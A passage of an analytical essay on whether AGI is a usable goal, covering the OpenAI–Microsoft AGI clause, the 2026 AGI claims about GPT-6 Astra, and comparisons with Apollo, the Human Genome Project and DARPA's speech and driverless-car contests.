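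OpenAI and Microsoft later replaced the board's judgment, at least in part, with a profit threshold. In December 2024, The Information described documents about a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The threshold makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would keep its license until OpenAI could afford to pay it back in full, but it has very little to do with intelligence.

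In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, and developers could get direct access to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

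Having an independent panel decide was fairer than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board alone, since neither company would have the final say. The panel would remove the conflict of interest, but its experts would still have needed a definition, and the companies did not publish the one in their contract. In February 2026 they said only that the definition had not changed.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have dropped the AGI clause. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, announced on April 27, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Neither company announced the end of the clause, but Willison infers it from the phrase about technology progress, and The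 Verge reached the same conclusion. This was at least the third revision of the partnership since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and there is no sign of a later revision that restores the clause.

A lot of money was at stake. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). In the next quarter it received $10 billion, about 11 percent of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Only part of this could have depended on AGI, because OpenAI also pays Microsoft for cloud computing.

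The clause's history is good evidence of how usable the goal is, because both companies had expensive lawyers and strong reasons to get the wording right. They tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel, and ended up with calendar dates. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms. A date doesn't depend on progress in AI, but nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. The companies may also have had other motives, since OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Microsoft's competitors and the April terms allowed that.

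### The announcements of September 2026

Four months after the clause apparently ended, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI. Under the April terms, his statement did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, the same statement from OpenAI could have started a formal dispute. No public evidence shows that Brockman timed his statement for this reason.

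Brockman hedged on whether Astra was AGI. Fried reported that Brockman, when asked whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was vaguer still in an interview recorded before the launch, Thompson's (2026) *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

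Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had claimed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company was not officially calling it AGI and that Brockman had given a personal opinion. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took Brockman to be making a historical claim, that people may someday look back on Astra as the start of an era, which nobody can refute now.

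On September 6 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had cited the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, but in late August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and Huang noted that another 400,000 would soon come online. He may be right about AGI, but he has a financial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells more processors if people believe it.

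The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared four days later. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It compared Astra's results with proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For some of these tests, including Turing's, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no test is generally accepted.

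Four of the available standards give quite different results for Astra:

| Standard | Who would judge | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not shown |
| Reported 2023 agreement: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI and Microsoft | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3: learns new games as efficiently as people | ARC Prize Foundation | 62.7% in the standard setup, 99.9% in the adapted one |
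| Marcus–Brundage list: eight of ten difficult tasks | The two men who wrote the list | Not shown |

The public evidence does not show that Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, two tests of practical computer work. Neither score measures how Astra compares with the people who do most jobs, and Bauschard also concluded that nobody had shown that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work.

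OpenAI could reply that its charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so Astra need not qualify alone. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several did together, which is the right rule for judging Astra but perhaps not for judging OpenAI's systems as a group.

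The profit test depends on what OpenAI's systems are able to earn, so whoever applies it would have to rely on a forecast. OpenAI's large payments to Microsoft don't help settle the question, because they are costs to OpenAI. Even with perfect accounts, profit would be a poor test of AGI. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and hardly anyone would call its search engine AGI. A truly general system could also fail the test if its owner gave it away for free.

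Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation that runs the test had already warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Huang and Brockman would have to ignore the test's designers to treat the result as proof.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up their list of ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. It includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, learning almost any new video game within hours and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. They considered success on eight tasks strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. That now looks harsh for the games and the proofs, since Astra has learned a few dozen simple, unfamiliar games and formalized one difficult proof. A strict judge could still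 withhold both points, because the tasks require learning almost any game and converting arbitrary proofs. Nobody has published evidence that Astra can do eight of the tasks.

Skeptics can choose among standards too. Musser points out that researchers used to redefine intelligence after each advance to exclude machines, and he thinks the leading AI companies now want to erase the distinction between machines and intelligent beings. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, said that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel's standard is so demanding that many competent people would fail it.

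No public authority had to decide whether AGI had been reached. The US government review that Brockman referred to is voluntary and doesn't amount to clearance for release, and the EU has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Markram at least had a funder that could demand changes, while Brockman made his claim without a contract, a regulator or an agreed test that could prove him wrong.

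### Whether a vague destination can still guide research

One possible reply to complaints about vague goals is that a destination with vague edges can still give a clear direction to people far from it.

A forum post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, gives the example of a holiday in New York. The travelers may disagree about which airport to use or whether to drive, but they all know roughly which way to go. Until they get closer, they don't need to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, or which theater.

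Suppose travelers have different destinations in mind, spread over 50 miles. From 3,000 miles away, the destinations all lie within about one degree of each other, so the travelers can set off together. From 50 miles away, the destinations span about 53 degrees. Once the travelers are among the destinations, two of them may have to walk in opposite directions.

The argument works only if the possible meanings are close together compared with the distance still to go, and if people can tell which way they are moving. The Human Brain Project fails the second condition. In 2014 scientists were very far from simulating a human brain, and they already disagreed about the direction. Markram wanted to build upwards from detailed models of cells, so he saw a bigger simulation as progress. Many of his critics thought it might be a waste of time, because scientists first had to understand more about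 how the brain produces thought and behavior.

The argument works better for AGI, at least for the past few years. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, language models improved at mathematics, writing and reasoning, which most definitions would count as progress. Developers could make these improvements without agreeing on exactly what would count as AGI. One exception was ARC-AGI-1, on which language models made little progress for about five years while becoming much more useful. Progress in that period looked rapid to people who cared about economic value but very slow to those who cared about efficient learning. And in the early decades of AI, rival camps shared the goal of thinking machines but disagreed about how to build them, so sharing the goal did not settle which approach to take.

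The New York post goes further and infers from the wide disagreement about AGI that it must be close. This inference is weak, because people also disagree about a goal when its name has had several meanings from the start, or when some of them profit from announcing early that it has been reached. Neuroscientists argued fiercely about the simulated brain when the best simulations were still millions of times too small.

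If a vague goal can still guide research while it is far off, AGI can be a reasonable goal for choosing what to research. It is a bad one for deciding when a payment stops or a license ends, because those decisions are made when AGI is close, and a system might then count as AGI under one definition but not another. Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first agreement in 2019, when AGI seemed far enough away that a vague term did little harm. As they got closer, the vagueness caused enough trouble that they replaced the term with dates.

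## Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Kennedy's goal for Apollo had a test and a deadline. On May 25, 1961, he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. At that point, one American had spent 15 minutes in space, none had orbited the Earth, and NASA didn't yet know how it would get anyone to the Moon. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's human spaceflight group, was aghast when he heard the speech over an aircraft radio.

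### Choosing a route to the Moon

The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* describes the three main routes to the Moon that NASA considered. In direct ascent, a single enormous rocket would launch a spacecraft that landed with all the fuel it needed to get home. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, a similarly large craft would land after being assembled or refueled in Earth orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, came back up and docked with it.

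The third route saved a lot of weight by leaving in lunar orbit whatever the astronauts didn't need on the surface. Anything that lands on the Moon needs fuel to slow it down and more fuel to lift it off again. In 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated that leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in orbit could cut the total weight by half or more. But if the docking failed, the astronauts would be stranded 240,000 miles from Earth.

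NASA had a clear goal but still did not consider every route fairly. In June 1961 one committee rejected lunar-orbit rendezvous. The next committee refused to discuss it because its instructions covered only docking in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, the Langley engineer who argued hardest for the idea, was on that second committee. In November he asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" in a letter to NASA's associate administrator, bypassing his superiors.

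By early 1962 Gilruth's group had come around, mainly because its engineers couldn't work out how astronauts would see to land a large spacecraft. At the other center that mattered, Wernher von Braun's in Huntsville, Alabama, most of the staff wanted Earth-orbit rendezvous. It would need advanced versions of the rockets they built and a platform in orbit that could later serve other purposes.

On June 7, 1962, von Braun overruled them. He told NASA headquarters that all the routes were feasible with enough time and money, but that lunar-orbit rendezvous offered the best chance of success within the decade. It needed one launch instead of two, and it let engineers design the lander separately from the capsule that had to survive re-entry. He added that if NASA didn't choose a route very soon, its chances of meeting the deadline would "fade away rapidly". NASA announced the choice on July 11,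 although Kennedy's science adviser still opposed it.

If NASA's only goal had been to lead the world in space, von Braun's staff would have had a good case, since a platform in orbit might have been worth more in the long run. The deadline gave everyone a common way to compare the routes, and it favored the one best for the landing over the one that might have been best for whatever came next. Von Braun acknowledged that lunar-orbit rendezvous had limited potential for growth and recommended building a cargo lander to make up for it, but NASA never built the lander.

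Hansen gives Houbolt much of the credit for the decision, while Gilruth maintained that NASA would have made the same choice without him. Either way, NASA took more than a year to settle on a route that one of its own engineers had worked out before Kennedy's speech.

### The test flights and the bill

A fixed date also made delays obvious early. In October 1962 NASA's schedule allowed for a first landing attempt in the second half of 1967. A year later George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first attempt might not happen until 1971, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. His predecessor had asked for over $400 million more, but Mueller cut test flights instead. Engineers would test all the parts of a rocket together on its first flight, rather than adding them one flight at a time. The plan had called for six uncrewed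 flights of the Saturn V rocket, but NASA made only two.

In November 1967 Owen Maynard, NASA's chief of mission operations, used blackboards around the Houston center to list six steps to the moon landing. The steps appear in *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (Carton, 2018), a study of how NASA's leaders used goals.

| Step | What NASA would test | Flight |
|---|---|---|
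| A | Saturn V, without a crew | Apollo 4 (1967) and Apollo 6 (1968) |
| B | Lander, without a crew | Apollo 5 (January 1968) |
| C | Command module with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 7 (October 1968) |
| D | Lander and command module with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 9 (March 1969) |
| E | Crewed tests in high Earth orbit | Skipped |
| F | Crewed tests in lunar orbit | Apollo 10 (May 1969) |
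| Landing | The whole mission | Apollo 11 (July 1969) |

Managers could change the order of the steps because they knew what each one was for. When the lander was late in 1968, they sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. Failures were also harder to hide than in the virus program. Two engines shut down early on Apollo 6, and engineers had to fix the cause before they put a crew on the next Saturn V.

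But a deadline can't remove every problem. A fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in January 1967 and delayed the program by more than a year. The lander was not ready for a Moon landing until the summer of 1969, and NASA doubts that more money would have helped, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve.

Kennedy's goal specified a result and a date but not a price. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. He expects Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, to spend about $105 billion. Apollo cost $25.8 billion in total in the dollars of the time, according to data Dreier compiled.

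### From broad aims to one objective

Andrew Carton, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, asked why grand aims inspire some employees and dispirit others. He thinks this happens because the breadth that makes an aim inspiring also makes it hard to connect with daily work. He searched about 60 long NASA documents, 95 published interviews and many other records for what leaders said about goals and how employees described their jobs.

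Carton describes four steps, and credits Kennedy with all of them:

1. Of NASA's three broad aims (better space technology, American preeminence in space and the advancement of science), he picked science.
2. He turned attention to something concrete, at first exploring the Moon and planets, then exploring the Moon, and finally landing a man there before 1970.
3. He set a few milestones. Project Mercury would put a person in orbit, Gemini would dock two spacecraft, and Apollo would do the rest.
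4. In his speeches he tied the landing back to the broad aim, for example by saying that new hopes for knowledge and peace were on the Moon.

Before 1961, NASA employees explained their work mostly through technical details and didn't mention the broad aims. Afterwards, some described wiring circuits or keeping accounts as putting a man on the Moon. The change had a drawback at first, because the landing seemed almost impossible and some scientists thought it was pointless. Two NASA physicists asked in a 1963 memo what positive values the country would get from it. The milestones helped make the goal believable, and there were few enough of them that people could keep the Moon in mind. Neil Armstrong recalled that when he concentrated on the thousands of small steps, he didn't think much about the end goal.

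This is a plausible account of how a specific goal can motivate people, but it covers only one successful case. Employees who look back on a success may remember feeling more purpose than they did, and Carton acknowledges that unhappy employees are hard to find. The janitor in his title never existed, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review points out, though real employees made similar remarks. NASA also had a very large budget and was competing with the Soviet Union, which could account for much of its employees' enthusiasm.

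The first of Carton's steps is doubtful, because NASA kept a broad aim alongside the moon landing. In a recorded meeting on November 21, 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He wanted to beat the Soviet Union and to make the landing the top priority. Webb disagreed. Nine days later, he and his deputies wrote to Kennedy that NASA's objective was to become "preeminent in all important aspects" of space. Kennedy accepted this, and NASA used "preeminence in space" as its watchword from then on.

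Webb also had a practical reason for resisting, which was that Apollo depended on some projects outside it. Robotic probes had to show what the lunar surface was like before engineers could finish the lander. NASA learned how to handle liquid hydrogen, which the upper stages of the Saturn V would burn, from Centaur, a rocket stage meant for launching probes. Cutting everything that didn't obviously serve the landing might have made the landing less likely.

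### Sequencing the genome before it was affordable

In 1961 NASA could at least list possible routes to the Moon, but the planners of the Human Genome Project had no affordable way to sequence the genome. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy began the project in October 1990, with partners in several other countries. They planned to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Reading a base then cost several dollars, and at $3 each the sequencing alone would have cost $9 billion.

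So the first five-year plan was for scientists to get the cost of sequencing below 50 cents a base, map landmarks along the chromosomes so that they could put the pieces in order later, and practice on smaller genomes, rather than start at one end of the human genome and keep going. Researchers finished sequencing yeast, with 12 million bases, in 1996, the bacterium *E. coli*, with fewer than 5 million, in 1997, and a roundworm, with 97 million, in 1998. Like Project Gemini, this work was useful even to people who cared only about the final goal, because laboratories learned to sequence on a large scale.

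The mapping went faster than expected, so in 1993 the planners replaced the first plan two years early. The new plan called for sequencing 80 million bases, from all organisms combined, by the end of fiscal 1998. By October 1998 the project had far exceeded this target, with about 180 million human bases and 111 million from other species. But the human bases made up only 6 percent of the human genome, and more than half of the project's 15 years had gone.

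In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private competitor, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments, read them and used computers to fit them together. The public project mostly did this one mapped section at a time, which was slower but less likely to put a fragment in the wrong place.

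The public project answered with a new plan that brought the finish forward from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft on the way. The trade-off between a draft and a finished sequence is easy to calculate. If machines read random fragments until they have covered each base *c* times on average, the share of bases they miss altogether is about

$$e^{-c}$$

An average of four reads per base misses about 1.8 percent of the genome, or 55 million of 3 billion bases, while an average of eight misses about 1 million. The draft therefore needed roughly half as much sequencing as the finished version, and it skipped the slow work of closing gaps by hand.

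On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the two teams' drafts together at the White House. The public draft covered about 90 percent of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes, and had about 150,000 gaps. Competition had probably made useful data available at least a year earlier, but had also led both teams to celebrate before either had finished. Because the public project had already published a stricter standard, nobody needed to argue about how much work was left, and its scientists continued for three more years.

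### What "finished" meant

In April 2003 the project announced that the human genome was finished. Its final targets and results show what that meant:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the gene-containing part | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | At least 99.99% |
| Cost per finished base | 25 cents | Under 9 cents |
| Capacity per year | 500 million bases | Over 1.4 billion bases |

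An accuracy of 99.99 percent allows one error in 10,000 bases, or up to about 300,000 errors in the whole genome. A later check found about one error in 100,000 bases. The United States had spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars on the genome project, slightly less than planned.

But "the gene-containing part" left out about 8 percent of the genome. Most of the missing sequence was repetitive, including the regions around the middle of each chromosome. The machines of the time read several hundred bases at once. If the same sequence repeats for tens of thousands of bases, a computer can't tell where a fragment that short belongs, however many fragments it has. Using machines that read much longer stretches, an international consortium published the first gapless sequence of a human genome in 2022, except for the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. The 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million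 bases and about 100 likely protein-coding genes.

The managers had therefore narrowed the goal to what their machines could do, as the managers of the Human Brain Project did later. But the genome project's managers stated the narrower goal in numbers and left out 8 percent of the original task, while the brain project's managers abandoned most of theirs. A biologist who needed the repetitive regions in 2003 could look up exactly what was missing.

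### What the landing and the sequence did not bring

Once Apollo had succeeded, the government had little reason to keep paying for it. NASA canceled three planned landings in 1970, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* reports that NASA's budget later seems to have fallen below the level it would have reached with steady growth and no Apollo.

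Supporters of new moonshots often say that Apollo paid for itself through technology that spread to the rest of the economy. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this for manufacturing. They couldn't simply compare places that received NASA money with places that didn't, because NASA chose firms that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. So they looked for a measure of who was ready for the space race that didn't depend on NASA's choices:

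1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet program to list the technologies that spaceflight required.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies.
3. They compared how those industries and others grew before and after the space race began, using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

Employment, output and capital grew by 35 to 50 percent more in the space-related industries, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025). But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Firms got bigger but had not become more productive even by the early 1990s. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared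 with 60 to 80 cents for typical government spending.

The 30-cent figure is uncertain. Kantor and Whalley (2023), a working-paper version of the study, estimated $1.60, so the result depends heavily on the method of calculation. The finding that productivity didn't spread is firmer, since it appears in both versions. It may still be too pessimistic, because the data exclude NASA's own laboratories, universities, foreign countries and every industry outside manufacturing, and so omit benefits such as satellite weather forecasts.

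Kantor thinks the spillovers were small because Apollo's engineers mostly combined and sped up existing technology. If so, relying on existing technology made the landing achievable in eight years but also limited what other industries could learn from Apollo. Whalley advises judging Apollo by what it was worth to send people to the Moon and bring them back. That is good advice for a program whose goal was worth its price, but it doesn't support starting a new moonshot mainly for its side effects.

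The genome project spread its results much more widely than Apollo did, but its promised medical benefits took longer than predicted. At the White House in 2000, Clinton said the sequence would revolutionize medicine for most, if not all, diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within about ten years and treatments perhaps five years after that. In 2010, researchers in Boston reported on 19,000 women they had followed for about 12 years. A score based on 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease did not improve predictions of who would develop it after accounting for the usual risk factors.

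The main reason is that hundreds or thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, contribute to most common diseases. The sequence was more useful for rare single-gene diseases and some cancers. It also helped researchers find a genetic switch that controls a fetal form of hemoglobin, and they used this discovery to develop a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Regulators first approved that treatment in 2023, twenty years after the project ended. The project's scientists could schedule the sequencing because they could specify the result, but nobody in 1990 could have written a five-year plan for a cure that depended on unknown biology.

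### Why Apollo is a poor model for social problems

In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) argue that people who want an Apollo or a Manhattan Project for climate change or disease have picked the wrong examples. In both programs, the federal government provided all the money, and the agency that funded the technology was also its user. The technology didn't have to displace a rival already in use and backed by powerful economic interests, and each program ended once its technology worked.

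A new clean energy technology meets none of these conditions. Millions of households and firms decide whether to buy it, most of them paid nothing toward the research, and the owners of existing power plants would prefer that they not buy it. The technology also has to keep improving for decades. Foray and colleagues recommend stable long-term funding, several competing approaches, help for early users and wide access to results. They cite the genome project as a success in providing access, because public funding kept its data open to any firm.

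Their argument is based on comparing programs in defense, farming, health and energy, not on a measured effect, but it shows a weakness in the case for clear goals. A government could define zero emissions as precisely as a Moon landing and still fail to reach that goal, because it doesn't employ the people who have to act. Similarly, the genome project's funders could finish the sequence themselves, but the medical benefits depended on drug companies, doctors, regulators and patients.

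Foray and colleagues did not discuss AI, but their conditions are easy to apply to it:

| Condition | Apollo | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One government pays | Yes | No: mostly companies and their investors |
| The funder is the user | Yes | Partly: developers use their own models, but most users are customers |
| No established rival to displace | Yes | No: existing software and human workers |
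| Success ends the program | Yes | No |

None of the four conditions fully holds for AI. The third causes less trouble for AI than for clean energy, because some of the most powerful software companies, including Microsoft and Google, are paying for the new technology themselves. The fourth is the furthest from being met. OpenAI released another model two months after its president's remarks about having reached AGI, and a company that stopped releasing models at that point would lose its customers to competitors.

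A government could restore some of these conditions. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Such a program could have one funder, which for military systems could also be the user. Congress would still have to decide what counts as completing the program.

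## Contests with a fixed test in speech, driving and protein folding

NASA and the genome project's funders decided who would do the work. A funder that can specify a result but doesn't know who is likely to achieve it can hold a contest instead. In AI and related fields, such contests usually use the common task framework. *Self Organizing Supply Chains for Micro-Prediction* (2019) describes its three parts, following the statistician David Donoho. Organizers publish examples with the right answers. Competitors use them to build systems that predict the answers. A referee then runs each system on examples no competitor has seen and reports the score.

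The referee also has to limit how often people can try. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a team submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. The best sheet will probably get about 66 right by chance. Organizers therefore cap the number of submissions while a contest is open, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023). After it closes, everyone can compare methods, and the losers can copy what worked.

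Early data challenges were less strict and could accept results that no referee could score automatically. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) gives the example of "revealing an interesting view" of the data.

ARC-AGI also has secret tests and a scoring rule, but its puzzles matter only as evidence of something broader. In the contests below, the task was much closer to what people wanted: a transcript of speech, a car that drives itself or the shape of a protein. A good score could therefore be worth having even if it was no evidence of general intelligence.

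### Harpy and the thousand-word target

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a letter attacking speech recognition research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he accused the field of attracting "untrustworthy engineers" who believed that a machine could soon follow ordinary continuous speech. He also complained that people learned little from the experiments beyond whether a particular machine had worked.

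Two years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began its Speech Understanding Research program anyway, against the advice of a committee that Pierce had chaired. Lawrence Roberts, who started the program, wanted a system that understood 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, led by the computer scientist Allen Newell, talked him down to a more modest set of targets for 1976:

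- Understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker.
- Handle 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a restricted subject.
- Misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences.
- Take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions per second.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce the September 1976 results in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Two of the four systems came from Carnegie Mellon University and two from the companies BBN and SDC.

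| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of words that could come next | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Not set | "Many" | Not set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
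| SDC's system | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy comfortably exceeded the targets, and did so in a computer terminal room instead of a quiet one. Its builders had combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and the way neighboring words run together into one network of 15,000 points. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. As someone spoke, Harpy compared each short segment of sound with the network and dropped any path that scored much worse than the best one so far, so it typically examined only about 3 percent of the network.

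The grammar made this far easier than understanding 1,000 words in free conversation. If any of Harpy's 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be about 10²¹ possible seven-word sentences. The grammar left 33 choices at each step, which gives about 43 billion sentences, roughly 25 billion times fewer. Harpy also could not recognize a sentence outside its network, so it would match an unexpected remark to the nearest permitted sentence.

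The 1971 targets did not specify how restrictive the grammar could be. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each step as Harpy's, so HWIM had a harder task when it made errors on 56 percent of sentences, but nobody could tell how much harder. Even the average number of choices is only a rough guide to difficulty. In a small experiment, Hearsay-II misunderstood about 12 percent of sentences on the 1,011-word task, but about 21 percent on a task with a smaller vocabulary and fewer choices on average, because the choices were spread more evenly through the sentence.

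DARPA ended the program without paying for the second five years. The National Research Council reports that the planners had not worked out in advance exactly how to test the systems, and that some researchers and DARPA managers thought the program had missed its objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the advisers who had set the targets, thought the program had met the main ones, "but that wasn't enough to save it". In his view, it had not produced an obviously good device to show people.

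The computing target may help explain why. On a machine that ran 2 million instructions per second, a good speed for the time, Harpy would have needed 14 seconds to process each second of speech. It could meet the specification and still be too slow for a commander to use. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. He led the Carnegie Mellon group, so he had a stake in that judgment, but the numbers support it. The program's managers reached their well-specified milestone, then found that it was not quite what they wanted.

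### Yearly tests and a slow route to products

DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, built the work around regular evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Speech systems were measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 100 words and the system gets six wrong, leaves out three and adds one, the rate is 10 percent.

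This answered part of Pierce's complaint, since anyone could now see which methods worked. Laboratories including those of AT&T and Cambridge University entered the yearly tests. The National Research Council credits the tests with spreading the best techniques to every participant, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches. That fits Koch and Peterson's account of how scored tasks helped lead to AI's later monoculture.

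The approach that did best had once seemed unlikely to succeed. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had treated speech as a statistical problem in a system called Dragon, first shown in 1974. Dragon recognized speech more accurately than Hearsay-I, the university's first system, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy's developers borrowed Dragon's single network. Baker and his wife Janet later founded a company. In July 1997, 21 years after Harpy passed its test, the company released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

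Yearly scoring also has drawbacks. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, noted that such laboratory evaluations rest on very strong assumptions. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the common task framework to other scientists, but warns that it has led some communities to focus almost entirely on optimizing the score.

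### Driverless cars in the desert

Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, according to R&D World. Anyone could check whether the military met this goal, and it came nowhere near. But the goal gave DARPA a reason to try a new approach, and in 2003 the agency decided to offer a prize instead of choosing a contractor.

| Year | Course | Main rules | Result | First prize |
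|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | No human help, 10 hours | 13 started, none finished | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | No human help, 10 hours | 23 started, 5 finished | $2 million, Stanford |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | Traffic law, other moving cars, 6 hours | 11 started, 6 finished | $2 million, Carnegie Mellon |

The first race ran from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) describes a Hummer steering itself down a dirt road and around the first curves. It went farther than any other entry but got stuck after just over seven miles. According to DARPA (2014), the agency announced the next race a day later, and 195 teams entered.

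The organizers kept the route secret until about two hours before the start, when they gave each team a list of map coordinates. Teams therefore could not rehearse the course, much as competitors in a speech contest could not practice on the test sentences. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that in October 2005 Stanford's car, Stanley, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and three others finished in less than seven and a half hours. A fifth car finished but went over the time limit.

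The two races, held 18 months apart, used mostly the same kinds of machines on similar terrain. The teams learned from the first race what had gone wrong, and the fixed test let them check whether they had corrected it. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, attributed its success to its emphasis on machine learning.

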